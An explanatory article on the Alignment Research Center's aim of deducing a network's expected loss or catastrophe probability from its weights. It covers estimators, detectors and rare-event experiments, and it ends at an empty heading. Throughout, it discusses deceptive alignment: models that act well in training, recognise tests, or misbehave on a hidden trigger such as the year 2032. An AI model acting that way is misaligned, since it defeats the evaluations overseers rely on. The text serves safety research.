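# Why researchers try to explain a neural network's expected training loss

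## What it means to explain a network's loss

Explaining a neural network's expected training loss means working out, from the numbers inside the network, why it makes so few mistakes on the kind of input it learned from. The idea comes mainly from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit whose mission is to align future machine learning systems with human interests. Paul Christiano founded it in 2021, according to the EA Forum's *Alignment Research Center* entry, and has recently returned as its executive director. ARC wants such explanations for safety reasons, but training loss is an ordinary quantity that every machine learning engineer works with.

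### The loss and its average

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Here θ is the full list of these numbers, x is an input, and f_θ(x) is the output. The input might be a photograph and the output a guess at the animal in it. In a chatbot, the input is the text so far and the output is a probability for each possible next word. The network computes its output through layers of simple arithmetic. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the products, applies a fixed non-linear function to the sums, and passes the results on.

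The loss, ℓ(θ, x), is a number that measures how bad the output on x is. If the loss depends on the right answer, we count that answer as part of x. For the animal classifier, the loss could be 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one, which makes the average loss the error rate. For a language model, the loss usually depends on the probability the model gave to the word that came next. It is one bit if that probability was a half and ten bits if it was 1 in 1,024.

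The training distribution, D, is the probability distribution from which the training inputs come. The expected loss is the average of ℓ over that distribution:

L(θ) = E[ℓ(θ, x)], for x drawn from D.

This average, L, covers every input D could produce, including photographs nobody has taken yet. The developer has only a finite training set, x₁ to x_m, and the average loss on that set is a different quantity. A network with enough parameters can memorise a thousand labelled photographs and do no better than chance on the next one, so its average loss on the training set is zero while L is high. ARC is trying to explain L. Anyone can compute the training-set average without any theory, by running the network on the m examples, but any value for L is partly a claim about inputs that nobody has run.

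Gradient descent is the standard method for finding a θ with a low loss. It starts from random parameters, and at each step it computes whether slightly increasing each parameter would raise or lower the loss, then moves all of them a little in the direction that lowers it. After very many steps, the network is good at its task. Each step uses the average slope over a small random batch of examples, because nobody can compute the slope of L itself, and so the method is usually called stochastic gradient descent. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, remark that this reliance on samples is so natural that people rarely question it.

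### Measuring the number and deducing it

Anyone can estimate a finished network's expected loss L by averaging its losses on N fresh inputs from D. The inputs must be fresh because θ has already adapted to the training inputs. The expected squared error of this estimate is the variance of the loss across inputs, divided by N. For a classifier that errs on a tenth of its inputs, the variance of the 0-or-1 loss is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, so 900 inputs give an expected squared error of 0.0001, or a typical error of one percentage point. Halving the typical error takes four times as many inputs. Wu and colleagues report squared errors in units of the variance, so the expected squared error from N samples is exactly 1/N for any network.

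One can also deduce the expected loss instead of estimating it from samples. Wu and colleagues compare this to evaluating a definite integral. Someone who wants the average of x² for x between 0 and 1 can average the squares of random points, or can use calculus to get one third. The same approach works for a small piece of a network, such as a single unit that takes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. If the inputs are independent standard normal variables, the weighted sum is also normal, with mean zero and a standard deviation s equal to the square root of the sum of the squared weights. The unit's average output is then s/√(2π), or about 0.4s, which can be calculated from the weights alone.

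Whole networks are much harder, and their expected loss usually can't be calculated exactly. One can still approximate it by describing how the inputs are distributed, then using the weights to work out roughly how the first layer's values are distributed, then the second layer's, and so on to the output. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) describes estimates of this sort, made without running the model. An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a plain layered network, and the ones in that work have random weights. The method does not yet handle trained networks, which are harder.

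ARC calls a deduced estimate "mechanistic". Its researchers acknowledge that the term has no formal definition, but they have a working rule. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), ARC's Mike Winer describes it as never assuming that unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour. Under this rule, one cannot conclude that a model's average loss is low because its loss was low on 100 random inputs. Nor, if two neurons' activations rise and fall together on 100 samples, can one assume that they do so in general. Both conclusions must be deduced from the weights.

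ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) has an example that shows how strict this is. A network takes strings of n bits, all equally likely, and outputs a number. A first rough analysis of the weights suggests that the average output is 0 and reveals nothing else. Suppose the network is then run on a hundred inputs and outputs 1 every time. The sampling estimate of the average is 1, but the mechanistic estimate is 100/2ⁿ, because each checked input changes only its own contribution to the average and the unchecked inputs keep the default of 0. The mechanistic estimate is roughly one ten-millionth for n = 30 and about 0.78 for n = 7, where there are only 128 possible inputs.

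Most people would reasonably bet on 1. If the network really does output 1 everywhere, ARC's researchers expect that there is a short explanation, such as a final layer that multiplies everything by zero and then adds 1. But the estimator may not return 1 until it receives that explanation.

An estimator that doesn't extrapolate from samples can sometimes be more accurate than one that does. Winer considers the whole numbers up to 2³⁰ (about a billion) and scores each one +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. To estimate the average score by sampling, you check m numbers, add up their scores and divide by m. The mechanistic estimator adds up the same scores but divides by 2³⁰, because it assumes a default score of 0 for every unchecked number, with no reason to expect either sign. With m = 100, the sampling estimate will typically be off by about 0.1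 through chance alone, while the mechanistic estimate is within a ten-millionth of zero, and the true average is very close to zero. Winer acknowledges that this kind of estimator could do terribly if its default assumptions were false. The rule against extrapolating allows the numbers to be picked at random, as long as they aren't treated as representative of the rest.

### Why anyone wants the deduced number

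Measuring a network's expected loss L on samples takes little compute and is accurate with enough samples. For a typical trained network, it gives a better estimate than researchers can now deduce from the weights. Deducing L is still worthwhile because getting it right requires understanding how the network works.

In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Paul Christiano gives the example of GPT-5.6, an OpenAI language model, solving randomly generated maths problems. Researchers can easily measure how often the model succeeds by giving it problems and counting the ones it solves, but predicting that rate by analysing how the model works is currently hopeless. Christiano thinks this inability to understand networks is at the root of the alignment problem, because people who do not know why a network works cannot tell which change in its inputs will make it stop working.

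ARC worries most about deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training so that it will be deployed, but intends to act differently once it is. Christiano points out that an AI that simply wanted to be deployed as widely as possible would do whatever it took to look aligned in every evaluation. Its measured loss could be as low as an honest model's, and we couldn't tell from the measurement that the two losses were low for different reasons.

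ARC wants to find the reason for a network's loss, and uses the loss estimate to test whether someone has found it. Suppose researchers measure a classifier's error rate by sampling and get 2%, but deduce a rate of 90% from everything they know about its weights. Then their analysis has missed something in the weights that makes the classifier accurate. As the analysis improves, the deduced figure should fall towards the measured one. An estimator that could use the measured figure would be useless for this test, which is why the hundred-inputs example is so strict.

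### What ARC means by an explanation

In *AlgZoo*, a collection of very small trained networks offered as test cases, ARC's researchers say that explaining a model optimised for a particular loss amounts to giving a mechanistic estimate of that loss. This differs from the everyday sense of an explanation as something a person understands. Explanations in ARC's sense can be more or less accurate. For example, if a model has to pick one of ten positions, putting its accuracy at 10% before any analysis already counts as a mechanistic estimate, though a very crude one.

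*Competing with sampling* distinguishes between an estimator, which is an algorithm that can be used for every network of a given design, and an explanation, π, which describes the structure of one particular network. The estimator takes θ and π and returns a number. In *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*, ARC compares this to checking a proof by computer, where a program takes a mathematical statement and a purported proof. π corresponds to the proof. The comparison is loose, because a proof checker rejects a bad proof, whereas *Competing with sampling* does not require the estimator to check that π is correct.

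A small logical circuit, also from ARC, shows what π contributes. The circuit has three input bits, each equal to 1 half of the time, and it outputs 1 when "x₁ and x₂" and "x₂ and x₃" both hold. Each condition holds a quarter of the time, so an estimator that treats them as independent multiplies the two probabilities and gets 1/16. The true average is 1/8, because x₂ occurs in both conditions and the circuit outputs 1 exactly when all three bits are 1. An explanation only needs to identify the shared bit for the estimator to correct its answer without running the circuit on any inputs.

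In a large network the structure would be far more intricate, and ARC does not expect people to follow it. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* describes explanations written in mathematics instead of natural language. ARC allows π to be as large as the network, up to a constant factor, and just as unreadable, so π for a model with a trillion parameters could contain a trillion numbers. Most interpretability research looks for a partial account that a human can understand, whereas ARC wants a complete account that an algorithm can use.

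The explanation π could simply contain the right answer for the estimator to copy, so an accurate estimate is evidence of a good explanation but not proof of one. *Competing with sampling* prevents this by requiring the same π to work for many related questions, picked at random after π is fixed. Another remedy, surprise accounting, penalizes an explanation for whatever it asserts without a reason.

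### Three candidates for the thing to explain

One could deduce quantities other than the expected loss from the weights, and ARC's writings do not always name the same one. *AlgZoo* names the loss, while *Competing with sampling* opens with the probability of a catastrophe. Defining that probability requires a catastrophe detector C, which is a trusted but possibly very slow procedure that labels an output 1 if it is catastrophic and 0 if not. The target is then the average of C(f_θ(x)) over some distribution of inputs, which has the same mathematical form as L, with C in place of the loss.

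The most demanding target for an explanation is the full input-output function, which gives the network's output for every possible input. For n-bit inputs, that means 2ⁿ values instead of a single average. The goal is an explanation that can answer nearly any question about these values, not a list of them. ARC's matching sampling principle partly reflects this goal. It is the conjecture that a suitably informed mechanistic estimate can be at least as accurate as sampling for the same amount of computation.

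Two networks can match on one of the three and differ on another. Both might have an error rate of 2%, equal to six decimal places, although one produces a catastrophe once in ten million inputs and the other never does. They might also match on both the error rate and the probability of a catastrophe but make their mistakes on entirely different inputs.

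## The case for the loss: it is what training optimised

ARC chose the loss from the three candidates in January 2026, when Jacob Hilton, its vice-president of research, published *AlgZoo*. His definition of an explanation concerns a model "optimized for a particular loss", so what needs explaining depends on the training. Suppose developers train one copy of a network to name the animal in a photograph and another to guess the country where it was taken. Explaining each copy means deducing how well it does the task it was trained on.

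ARC's writings contain most of an argument for this choice, though in scattered places and with some premises unspoken. In order, the steps are:

1. Training changed the weights only to lower the expected loss, L. (ARC describes the model as optimised for the loss. The word "only" goes further than ARC does.)
2. A low L is therefore the one fact about the network that selection guarantees, and it calls for a reason. (ARC holds that surprising facts have reasons. The link to selection is an inference.)
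3. Training built up that reason step by step, so an algorithm could build an explanation alongside. (ARC states this.)
4. The network's other behaviour comes from the same learned machinery. (This is an unspoken premise.)
5. The same explanation can therefore answer other questions about the network. (ARC states this as an aim. Deriving it from an explanation of the loss is an inference.)

### Why a low loss calls for a reason

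A network that guessed at random among ten animals would label all of a hundred new photographs correctly about once in 10¹⁰⁰ attempts. A trained network with a 1% error rate would do so more than a third of the time. Nobody would attribute that to luck, and ARC's no-coincidence principle extends this judgement to every sufficiently surprising fact about a computation.

However, luck can explain more when someone has searched for it. If a developer generates 1,024 random networks and keeps the best, its loss will be unusually low, and the only explanation may be that the developer picked it. Picking one network from 1,024, or 2¹⁰, is ten bits of selection. ARC's standard for full understanding also allows for selection. The surprise within the explanation plus the surprise left over afterwards should be no more than the number of bits of optimisation that went into selecting the network.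 That number is at most the number of bits it takes to store the weights. ARC's *Competing with sampling* describes an extreme case, in which a training algorithm tries random weights until it finds a freakish set. The explaining algorithm can then only report that the weights are freakish, and ARC accepts this as an explanation.

In the 2023 interview *Paul Christiano*, Christiano told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that GPT-4 could get billions of things right by coincidence, because it has so many parameters to adjust to the data. But if a network with a billion parameters solves a problem for every input of length 1,000, there are far too many inputs for coincidence to explain its success. Step 2 is therefore much stronger for the expected loss than for the average loss on the training set, which a large enough network can lower by memorising.

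Gradient descent lowered the loss, but knowing this doesn't explain how the network's weights produce a low loss. ARC's Mike Winer discusses AlphaZero, a neural network that learned board games without any training data. In principle, the rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed determine every weight in it. Someone with that recipe could repeat the training and get the same weights without knowing how they produce good moves. Winer tentatively suggests that a useful explanation might combine the short recipe with a series of longer programs that each take less time to run.

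### Building the explanation during training

*Competing with sampling* states step 3 as a conjecture. The training algorithm T turns a random seed into weights θ, where the seed fixes the initial weights and the random choices of data. ARC conjectures that for every T there is an explaining algorithm E that turns the same seed into an explanation π and takes at most a constant factor longer than T. E observes the training and adds to π as T adds structure to θ to lower the loss. If E takes exactly as long as T, the total computation doubles, which ARC considers a small sacrifice for avoiding a catastrophe.

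Christiano sketched the reasoning in late 2022, in ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?*. He considers a form of training cruder than gradient descent that tries small random changes to the weights and keeps those that lower the loss. Suppose we have a good explanation of the network at one step, and the next step changes the weights slightly. If the explanation needs a change no larger than the change to the weights, a random search should find the new explanation about as quickly as training found the new weights.

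That condition can fail, and Christiano's example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to fixed rules. The rules take perhaps 200 bits to write down, but the reason for some correlation between cells might be a particular pattern of 250 cells. An explanation can therefore be much larger than the system it explains. Christiano answers that such a pattern produces a large correlation only if it often arises by chance in the simulation, so a search that uses as much computation as the simulation should find it too. He called the resulting bound on the difficulty of finding explanations plausible, but had neither a proof nor a clear counterexample.

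ARC also wants to watch training in case the finished network is too scrambled to analyse. Most cryptographers believe any program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no efficient analysis of its code reveals more than its inputs and outputs do. Winer points out that if a network's weights were scrambled like this, analysing the finished network would be hopeless in the worst case. Someone who had recorded each piece of structure as it appeared during training would not have to unscramble anything.

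An explanation that grows with the network has to begin with pre-training, the first and usually most expensive stage of building a language model. The developer trains the network to predict the next word in an enormous body of text. At this stage the network has no other tasks, and nobody could sensibly label its output, a list of probabilities for the next word, catastrophic or safe. The next-word loss is therefore the only target available. ARC hopes that an explanation of this loss will be general enough to adapt later, when the developer turns the network into an assistant or an agent. This has some precedent, since a comparatively short period of further training is enough to turn a next-word predictor into an assistant.

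This practical reason doesn't depend on the five steps, so someone who rejected step 2 could still accept it. But it only settles where to start. It also makes the plan depend on an explaining algorithm observing training from the beginning, so a company that keeps building on an old pre-trained model without such a record might have to train a new one from scratch.

### From the loss to other questions

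Steps 4 and 5 make the loss interesting for safety. Training might give the animal classifier a fur detector, because recognising fur helps to tell a dog from a lizard. If the network then labels a fluffy sofa "dog", the fur detector is probably responsible, even though the training distribution contained no sofas. An explanation of the classifier's loss that covered the fur detector would also help to predict this mistake. The same might hold for a language model that schemes against its developers. It would presumably have to plan, remember and model other people, using abilities it acquired because they lowered the loss.

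Training doesn't shape every part of a network, though. Suppose a unit outputs zero whenever its weighted sum is negative, and the sum is well below zero for every training input. Small changes to the weights going into and out of this unit don't affect the loss, so gradient descent leaves them at their random initial values. An explanation of the loss only has to show that the unit stays off. If an unfamiliar input turns the unit on, its effect on the output depends on those untrained weights, which the explanation may not cover.

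Step 5 faces a related difficulty even on familiar inputs, because mistakes in an explanation can cancel out in an average. An explanation might overestimate how often the classifier recognises dogs, underestimate how often it recognises cats, and still give the right error rate. ARC's stated ambition in *AlgZoo* is to exploit the structure in a model fully enough to estimate "any quantity of interest", and a correct estimate of L does not by itself show that anyone has done so.

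### Why not explain a safety property directly?

A low loss needs explaining because it would be astonishing for a network with random weights, before any training, to have one. A more obvious target would be a property that people care about for its own sake, such as "this model never tries to seize control", but the untrained network has that property too, and needs no special explanation for it. Christiano made a similar point to Patel, saying that most of what a random network does is what one would expect from a random function, and that behaviours that need explaining emerge gradually during training.

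A trained model that has never seized control may simply have been too weak to do so, or may never have had an opportunity. Pre-training does not score attempts to seize control, so researchers who search the weights for a mechanism that prevents them might be looking for something that doesn't exist. A low loss, however, can't result from a lack of opportunity, because the loss scores the network on every input.

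The loss also has an exact definition, usually a few lines of code. ARC would need an equally exact definition of good behaviour, in the form of a mathematical function that scores a model's outputs. Winer observes that no concise set of mathematical rules has captured morality well. He considers this the most neglected part of ARC's agenda.

The contrast is less sharp for a modern chatbot than for a newly pre-trained model, because developers train chatbots to refuse harmful requests and test them for dangerous behaviour before release. This selects for safety to some extent, but only in the situations that developers create. Christiano said in a discussion of *Returning to ARC* that a loss computed from behaviour cannot depend on what the model does outside the training distribution. The same is true of the next-word loss. An explanation of either loss would have to supply information about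 unfamiliar situations that the loss does not contain.

### Did training optimise only the loss?

Taken literally, step 1 is false. One reason is that gradient descent never computes L. If the developer uses each example only once, every batch is a fresh sample from the training distribution, and the steps follow the slope of L downwards on average. If the developer reuses the same examples many times, training lowers the average loss on those examples, and L falls only to the extent that the network generalises. Developers check this on held-out examples, and that check is better evidence that L is low than the training itself.

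Training also often includes weight decay, which adds a small penalty proportional to the sum of the squared weights. The models in *AlgZoo* were trained with a little of it. The penalty needs no deep explanation because it is a simple function of the weights. But it affects which network training produces, since it favours smaller weights when two networks have the same loss.

The architecture and the initial weights matter too. *Model Zoos* (2022) notes that even with the same dataset and architecture, different random initialisations or training settings lead to different minima of the loss, and so to different weights. *How likely is deceptive alignment?* describes a possible world of "high path dependence", where separate training runs can converge to very different models. In Cognitive Revolution's *Embryology of AI*, Jesse Hoogland and Daniel Murfet, who founded the research organisation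 Timaeus, describe studying points in the space of weights where a single model can change internally while its performance stays the same.

This variety is only a small problem for ARC. It means that nobody could work out how a network functions from its loss alone, but ARC doesn't propose to do that. The estimator receives the actual weights, and the explaining algorithm has access to the actual training run, including its random starting point.

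Training in several stages is a bigger problem, because "optimized for a particular loss" no longer has a single meaning. After pre-training, developers usually train a language model on example conversations, and then with reinforcement learning, which strengthens behavior that people or automatic checks score highly. Each stage has its own objective, and training on a later one can make the network worse at an earlier one. By the end, the next-word loss on ordinary text may no longer be at a minimum, although most of the network's mechanisms probably formed during pre-training, when that loss was the objective. In reinforcement learning, the model's actions also partly determine which inputs it sees next, so D changes as θ changes. The small *AlgZoo* models avoid these problems because they have one loss and a fixed distribution. For a chatbot, the natural extension of Hilton's definition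 would be to explain the result of every stage, so there would be several targets.

Finally, developers try different methods and keep whatever seems to work better, which Christiano calls "grad student descent". Their criteria include cost, speed, popularity with users and performance on safety tests. This is a small amount of selection when measured in bits. A thousand yes-or-no decisions come to at most a thousand bits, whereas the weights of a model with a trillion parameters, at 16 bits each, could hold up to 16 trillion, although the true amount of optimisation may be much lower. But a few bits can matter a great deal. If a company has two models with equal losses and releases the one that does better on a safety test, one bit of selection that didn't depend on the loss determines which model the public gets.

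So selection guarantees other facts besides a low loss. Still, when a network has a single stage of training, most of the selection is for low loss. That seems to be enough for steps 2 and 3, which need strong selection for the loss but allow selection for other things too. The loss does not have a unique status for a chatbot, because there is a similar case for explaining its scores from reinforcement learning.

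### Accuracy and cross-entropy

In *AlgZoo*, Hilton writes about explaining a model's accuracy, but notes in a footnote that training minimised cross-entropy, which is closely related to accuracy. Cross-entropy is the loss from the earlier language-model example, and it rises as the model gives the right answer a lower probability.

Selecting for low cross-entropy also selects for accuracy, because the average cross-entropy in bits is an upper bound on the error rate. If a model's top answer is wrong, it gave the right answer a probability of at most a half, so its cross-entropy on that input is at least one bit. A model with an average cross-entropy of 0.05 bits therefore makes mistakes on at most 5% of inputs.

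The reverse does not hold, since explaining a model's accuracy may explain almost nothing about its loss. Suppose a model has to choose among three positions and always gives the right one a probability of 34% and the others 33% each. Its accuracy is perfect, but its cross-entropy is 1.56 bits, only slightly better than the 1.58 bits it would get by assigning equal probabilities.

Using accuracy in place of cross-entropy is reasonably safe for the *AlgZoo* models, provided the cross-entropy is low, because their tasks have definite right answers, such as the position of the second-largest number in a list. It isn't safe for language. Suppose that in some context, one word follows 60% of the time and another word 40%. A model that gives these probabilities has the same top answer and the same accuracy as a model that gives 99% and 1%, but the first has a cross-entropy of 0.97 bits and the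 second 2.67 bits. Accuracy also ignores how much probability a model gives to very unlikely outputs, which matter most in estimating rare disasters.

### Selection for low loss is not a desire for low loss

The argument does not require the network to have low loss as a goal. Gradient descent adjusts the weights to lower the loss, whatever those adjustments do inside the network. An animal classifier can have a very low loss without representing the concept of a loss in its weights, and after training it can run without anyone computing the loss.

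Some networks might still pursue a low loss. Christiano thinks it is unclear whether scaling up current training would produce models that robustly seek reward. A reward-seeking model, like a deceptively aligned one, could score as well as a model that simply does its job.

### How ARC arrived at the loss

ARC earlier aimed to explain particular behaviours. In late 2022, Christiano's example was a model that often predicts a smiling human face on camera. The explanation had to be specific enough to distinguish a model that predicts a person will stand in front of the camera from one that predicts someone will tamper with it. ARC wanted to use such explanations for mechanistic anomaly detection.

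The examples in 2023 were more violent but had the same form. On AXRP (2023), a podcast about AI risk research, ARC researcher Mark Xu described a system that had "murdered zero humans" on a training set. The question was whether that would continue elsewhere. Christiano asked why a model never stabs anyone on the training distribution, and told Patel that ARC was always talking about explaining "some behavior from a model".

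By October 2024, ARC was more concerned with how to divide up its effort. In *A bird's eye view of ARC's research*, Hilton judged that it would probably be too hard to find good explanations for every aspect of a model's behaviour. ARC proposed to tailor explanations to behaviours with potentially catastrophic consequences, and to require the explanations to be good only where that was relevant to those behaviours. Around the same time, its researchers were working on tiny networks that find the second-largest number in a list. These networks have no catastrophic behaviour to single out, so the natural question is why they get the answer right so often.

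In 2025, *Competing with sampling* still aimed to estimate the probability of a catastrophe, but it already described an explaining algorithm that follows whatever structure training builds to lower the loss. *AlgZoo* then made the loss part of the definition of an explanation. This meant ARC no longer had to choose a behaviour in advance, since every training run has a loss. The plan that Winer set out later in 2026 still ends with estimating how likely the model is to fail catastrophically, and with further training to lower that estimate.

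## The case for explaining the probability of a catastrophe instead

The expected loss is an average, so rare events can barely change it even when they are disastrous. If a language model did something disastrous on one input in ten million, and each disaster added 100 bits to its loss, the average would rise by only 0.00001 bits. But if the model answered a billion questions, it would cause about a hundred disasters. Someone who wants explanations for safety therefore has good reason to explain the probability of a catastrophe directly.

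### Joining the model to a detector

Suppose an AI assistant M reads a project description x and suggests an action M(x). ARC's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* (2024) defines catastrophic behaviour as behaviour that must never occur in the real world. Destroying all life on Earth is catastrophic in this sense, whereas a self-driving car hitting a pedestrian is undesirable but not catastrophic. A detector C labels catastrophic actions 1 and all others 0.

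If C is also a neural network, then M followed by C is one larger network that turns x into a 0 or a 1. The average of such an output is the probability that it is 1:

E[C(M(x))] = P(C(M(x)) = 1), for x drawn from D.

Researchers can choose any distribution of inputs as D. Explaining this quantity means deducing from the weights of both networks why the combined network almost never outputs 1.

A developer with a fast, reliable C could block every action that C flags, and wouldn't need any of this. David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC until January 2025, points out that assuming such a detector would assume away the whole problem. ARC usually made a weaker assumption, that C is reliable but far too slow to check everything M does. A developer might build this slower C from a weaker model that people trust, by giving that model much more computing time than M had. ARC suggests that the weaker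 model could also query M about each part of an action, run its own experiments, and flag anything it did not understand.

ARC asks that the detector C have a reasonable chance of catching each catastrophe, and that some useful model M exist that almost never triggers it. A benign model is very unlikely to produce something as complicated as a catastrophe by accident. A deceptive model that looks for chances to do harm will sometimes misjudge whether it is in a test, so its probability of triggering C should be much higher, though still tiny. Even a rough estimate of this probability could then be enough to distinguish the two models.

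### Training against the estimate

Developers already use adversarial training, in which a red team (testers who play the attacker) searches for inputs that make the model misbehave, and the developers train the model on those inputs. ARC's proposal in *Competing with sampling* generalises this. One process adjusts the input distribution D to raise the probability of a catastrophe, E[C(M(x))], while another adjusts the weights of M to lower it. The attacker only has to find a distribution on which the estimated risk is noticeable, rather than a single bad input.

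Hilton's talk *Low probability estimation* (2025) gives the example of a model that checks on every input whether it is 2032 yet. It behaves well if it isn't and does something completely different if it is. Testers could show it newspaper articles with altered dates, but a clever model might recognise the test from an implausible president's name. Hilton suggests randomising whatever the testers can't guess. If they draw three details at random from a thousand options each, one article in a billion will have all three right, so they will probably never see it. But an estimator might find three neurons that each check one detail, and work out that the model behaves badly when all three fire. It could then estimate the risk at about one in a billion, and training could lower that risk.

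This loop also weakens the objection that a model may behave well for no particular reason, because training against C selects for good behaviour. After enough rounds, a low probability of catastrophe results from training, just as a low loss does.

### An event that never turns up in samples

The loop needs estimates of probabilities far too small to measure directly. In ARC's example of how structure could help, a detector outputs 1 only if three conditions all hold. Each condition holds for one input in a million, and the three are known to be independent from an analysis of M, C and D. The probability of a catastrophe is then 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸. Measuring this directly would take roughly 10¹⁸ samples, or more than 30,000 years at a million samples a second. Measuring the conditions separately would take about three million samples, or three seconds. ARC thinks that understanding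 the individual conditions could reduce the number of samples further.

The saving depends on knowing that the conditions are independent. If they always occurred together, the true probability would be one in a million, which is a trillion times higher. *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* has a more extreme example with twenty features, each active on one input in a hundred. The probability that all twenty are active at once is 10⁻⁴⁰ if they are independent, but 1 in 100 if they always coincide.

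Matolcsi discusses a harder case in a critical post, also called *Low Probability Estimation*. A model behaves catastrophically on prompts that are extremely untrue, unnecessary and unkind, and each property appears in two prompts out of 10,000. If the properties were independent, a prompt would have all three with probability (2/10,000)³, or 8 × 10⁻¹². But unkind prompts may well be untrue more often than others. This correlation comes from the people who write prompts, so the model's weights may not contain it. ARC holds that the estimate needs to reflect the correlation only if the model has learned it. Matolcsi finds that reasonable, but expects it to rule out useful predictions of how often a model will misbehave by accident.

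### Spending effort where it matters

The main argument for this target is that it avoids wasted effort. A large language model has learned spelling, French verbs, chess openings and the capitals of countries, all of which lower its next-word loss. A complete explanation of that loss has to cover all of them, though few affect whether the model will cause a catastrophe. ARC called the problem of where to direct limited explanation effort "capacity allocation", and its 2024 plan was to solve it by tailoring explanations to catastrophic behaviours.

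ARC planned to search for explanations automatically, scoring candidates within a fixed computing budget, so the choice of score would determine what the search covered before the budget ran out. One method in *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* describes each layer's activity as a combination of features, chosen to fit that activity best on average. A feature for "lethality" might be very useful for estimating the risk of catastrophe but almost useless for describing typical inputs, so the search would be unlikely to include it. A search that scored explanations by how well they accounted for the average loss could miss such features for the same reason.

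Matolcsi worries that a search could also explain too much. A model may have learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without learning any theory that connects the two. If the score rewards unified explanations, the search might use up its resources rediscovering Newton's theory of gravity, which the model never used, and never get to explaining deception.

Researchers could use the detector to set priorities. They could start from C's output, find the features inside C that push it towards 1, then find the parts of M that drive those features, and continue backwards through M, leaving everything else unexplained. It is unclear how much work this would save, because planning, memory and the modelling of other people all matter for catastrophes and may take up a large part of a capable model.

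### Experiments on rare outputs

In 2024, ARC tested whether looking inside a network helps to estimate the probability of rare events (Wu and Hilton, *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*). Wu and Hilton used three small transformers (the kind of network behind chatbots), with one, two and four layers. In place of a catastrophe, they estimated the probability that the model's top choice for the next token (a word or piece of a word) was a particular target. They built inputs by drawing each token independently from one of eight distributions, such as English words, Spanish words or pieces of Python code.

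For nearly every model and distribution, the experiments covered 256 targets with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. The true probabilities came from running each model on 2³² (about 4.3 billion) random inputs. Each estimation method was limited to about 2¹⁶ (65,536) runs, in which ordinary sampling would usually not produce the target even once.

Two of the methods used importance sampling, which draws inputs from an altered distribution that makes the target more common and then corrects for the change. An input that is a thousand times more common in the altered distribution counts for a thousandth as much. One version changed the probability of each token separately. The other took a random walk through whole inputs, so it could make use of combinations of tokens.

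The best method that used the network's internals was quadratic logit decomposition. It ran the model on 65,536 ordinary inputs, recorded the activations just before the output, and split each set of activations into two uncorrelated parts, a and b. It then treated the two parts as independent and combined every a with every b, which gave 4.3 billion artificial sets of activations. The estimate was the fraction of these that would produce the target. A sorting trick avoided checking each pair individually.

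For a true probability p and an estimate q, the score was p/q − ln(p/q) − 1. A perfect estimate scores 0, one that is ten times too high scores 1.4, and one that is ten times too low scores 6.7. This score is undefined for an estimate of zero, so Wu and Hilton first adjusted each method's estimates with a curve that they fitted to the true probabilities of other targets. The average scores were as follows, with lower being better:

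| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess (a stand-in for ordinary sampling) | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Quadratic logit decomposition | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Importance sampling, separate tokens | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Importance sampling, random walk | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

The method that used internals beat ordinary sampling but lost to both kinds of importance sampling at every size. Its lead over the constant guess shrank from 0.80 with one layer to 0.46 with four. More samples helped only up to a point, which Wu and Hilton attributed to the assumption that a and b are independent. Matolcsi regards the experiment as a negative result for ARC's methods. But it was a weak test of ARC's larger idea, because the method looked only at the end of the network and relied on samples, whereas ARC wants to deduce the answer from every layer.

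Another weakness of importance sampling, which this experiment couldn't reveal, is that it has to find inputs that cause the event. Wu and Hilton imagine a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, which is a scrambled string of 256 bits. Finding an input that produces a chosen string is infeasible, but treating the output as random gives an estimated probability of about 2⁻²⁵⁶. Because importance sampling relies on finding bad inputs, training a model to lower the estimate is essentially ordinary adversarial training. A new kind of training would need estimates that don't rely on finding those inputs.

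More recent results have complicated the ranking. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) object that a real user could not fit a curve to the true probabilities, because those are what the user wants to know. They re-evaluated the methods on the same benchmark with a score that allows estimates of zero. Importance sampling often gave exactly zero for the rarest targets, while quadratic logit decomposition tended to overestimate.

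Parulekar and Liu's method also works on internal activations, but approaches the rare event in stages. It could, for example, keep the 10% of activations that come closest to producing the target, generate more like them, keep the closest 10% of those, and so on. Eight stages would correspond to a probability of 10⁻⁸. When the score treated overestimates and underestimates about equally, this method beat all earlier methods on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with quadratic logit decomposition on the two-layer model. When the score penalized underestimates much more heavily, quadratic logit decomposition did better because its estimates were high. A developer who fears missing a catastrophe more than raising a false alarm might therefore prefer quadratic logit decomposition, even though it is less accurate.

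That method still draws samples from a distribution that Parulekar and Liu fitted to the activations, so it does not explain why an event is rare. Wu and colleagues developed algorithms that produce estimates by deduction instead. According to Parulekar and Liu, these algorithms can also outperform sampling on rare events, but only in networks with random weights.

Researchers have used clever sampling to make estimates for much larger models. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) estimates how often a fixed prompt leads to a harmful answer. The method steers a copy of the model towards harmful answers, samples from the copy, and corrects for the steering. It requires access to the weights and relies on another language model, which can make mistakes, to judge which answers are harmful. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra,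 Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimated the probability of severe resource consumption without access to the weights. They studied ten open-weight models and two frontier models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with as few as 200 evaluations.

These results make the probability of rare behaviour a more practical target, but they also reduce the need to explain it, because sampling may be enough when a search can find the behaviour. The case for an explanation depends on behaviour that a search can't find, such as that of the model triggered by the year 2032.

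### Doubts about the detector

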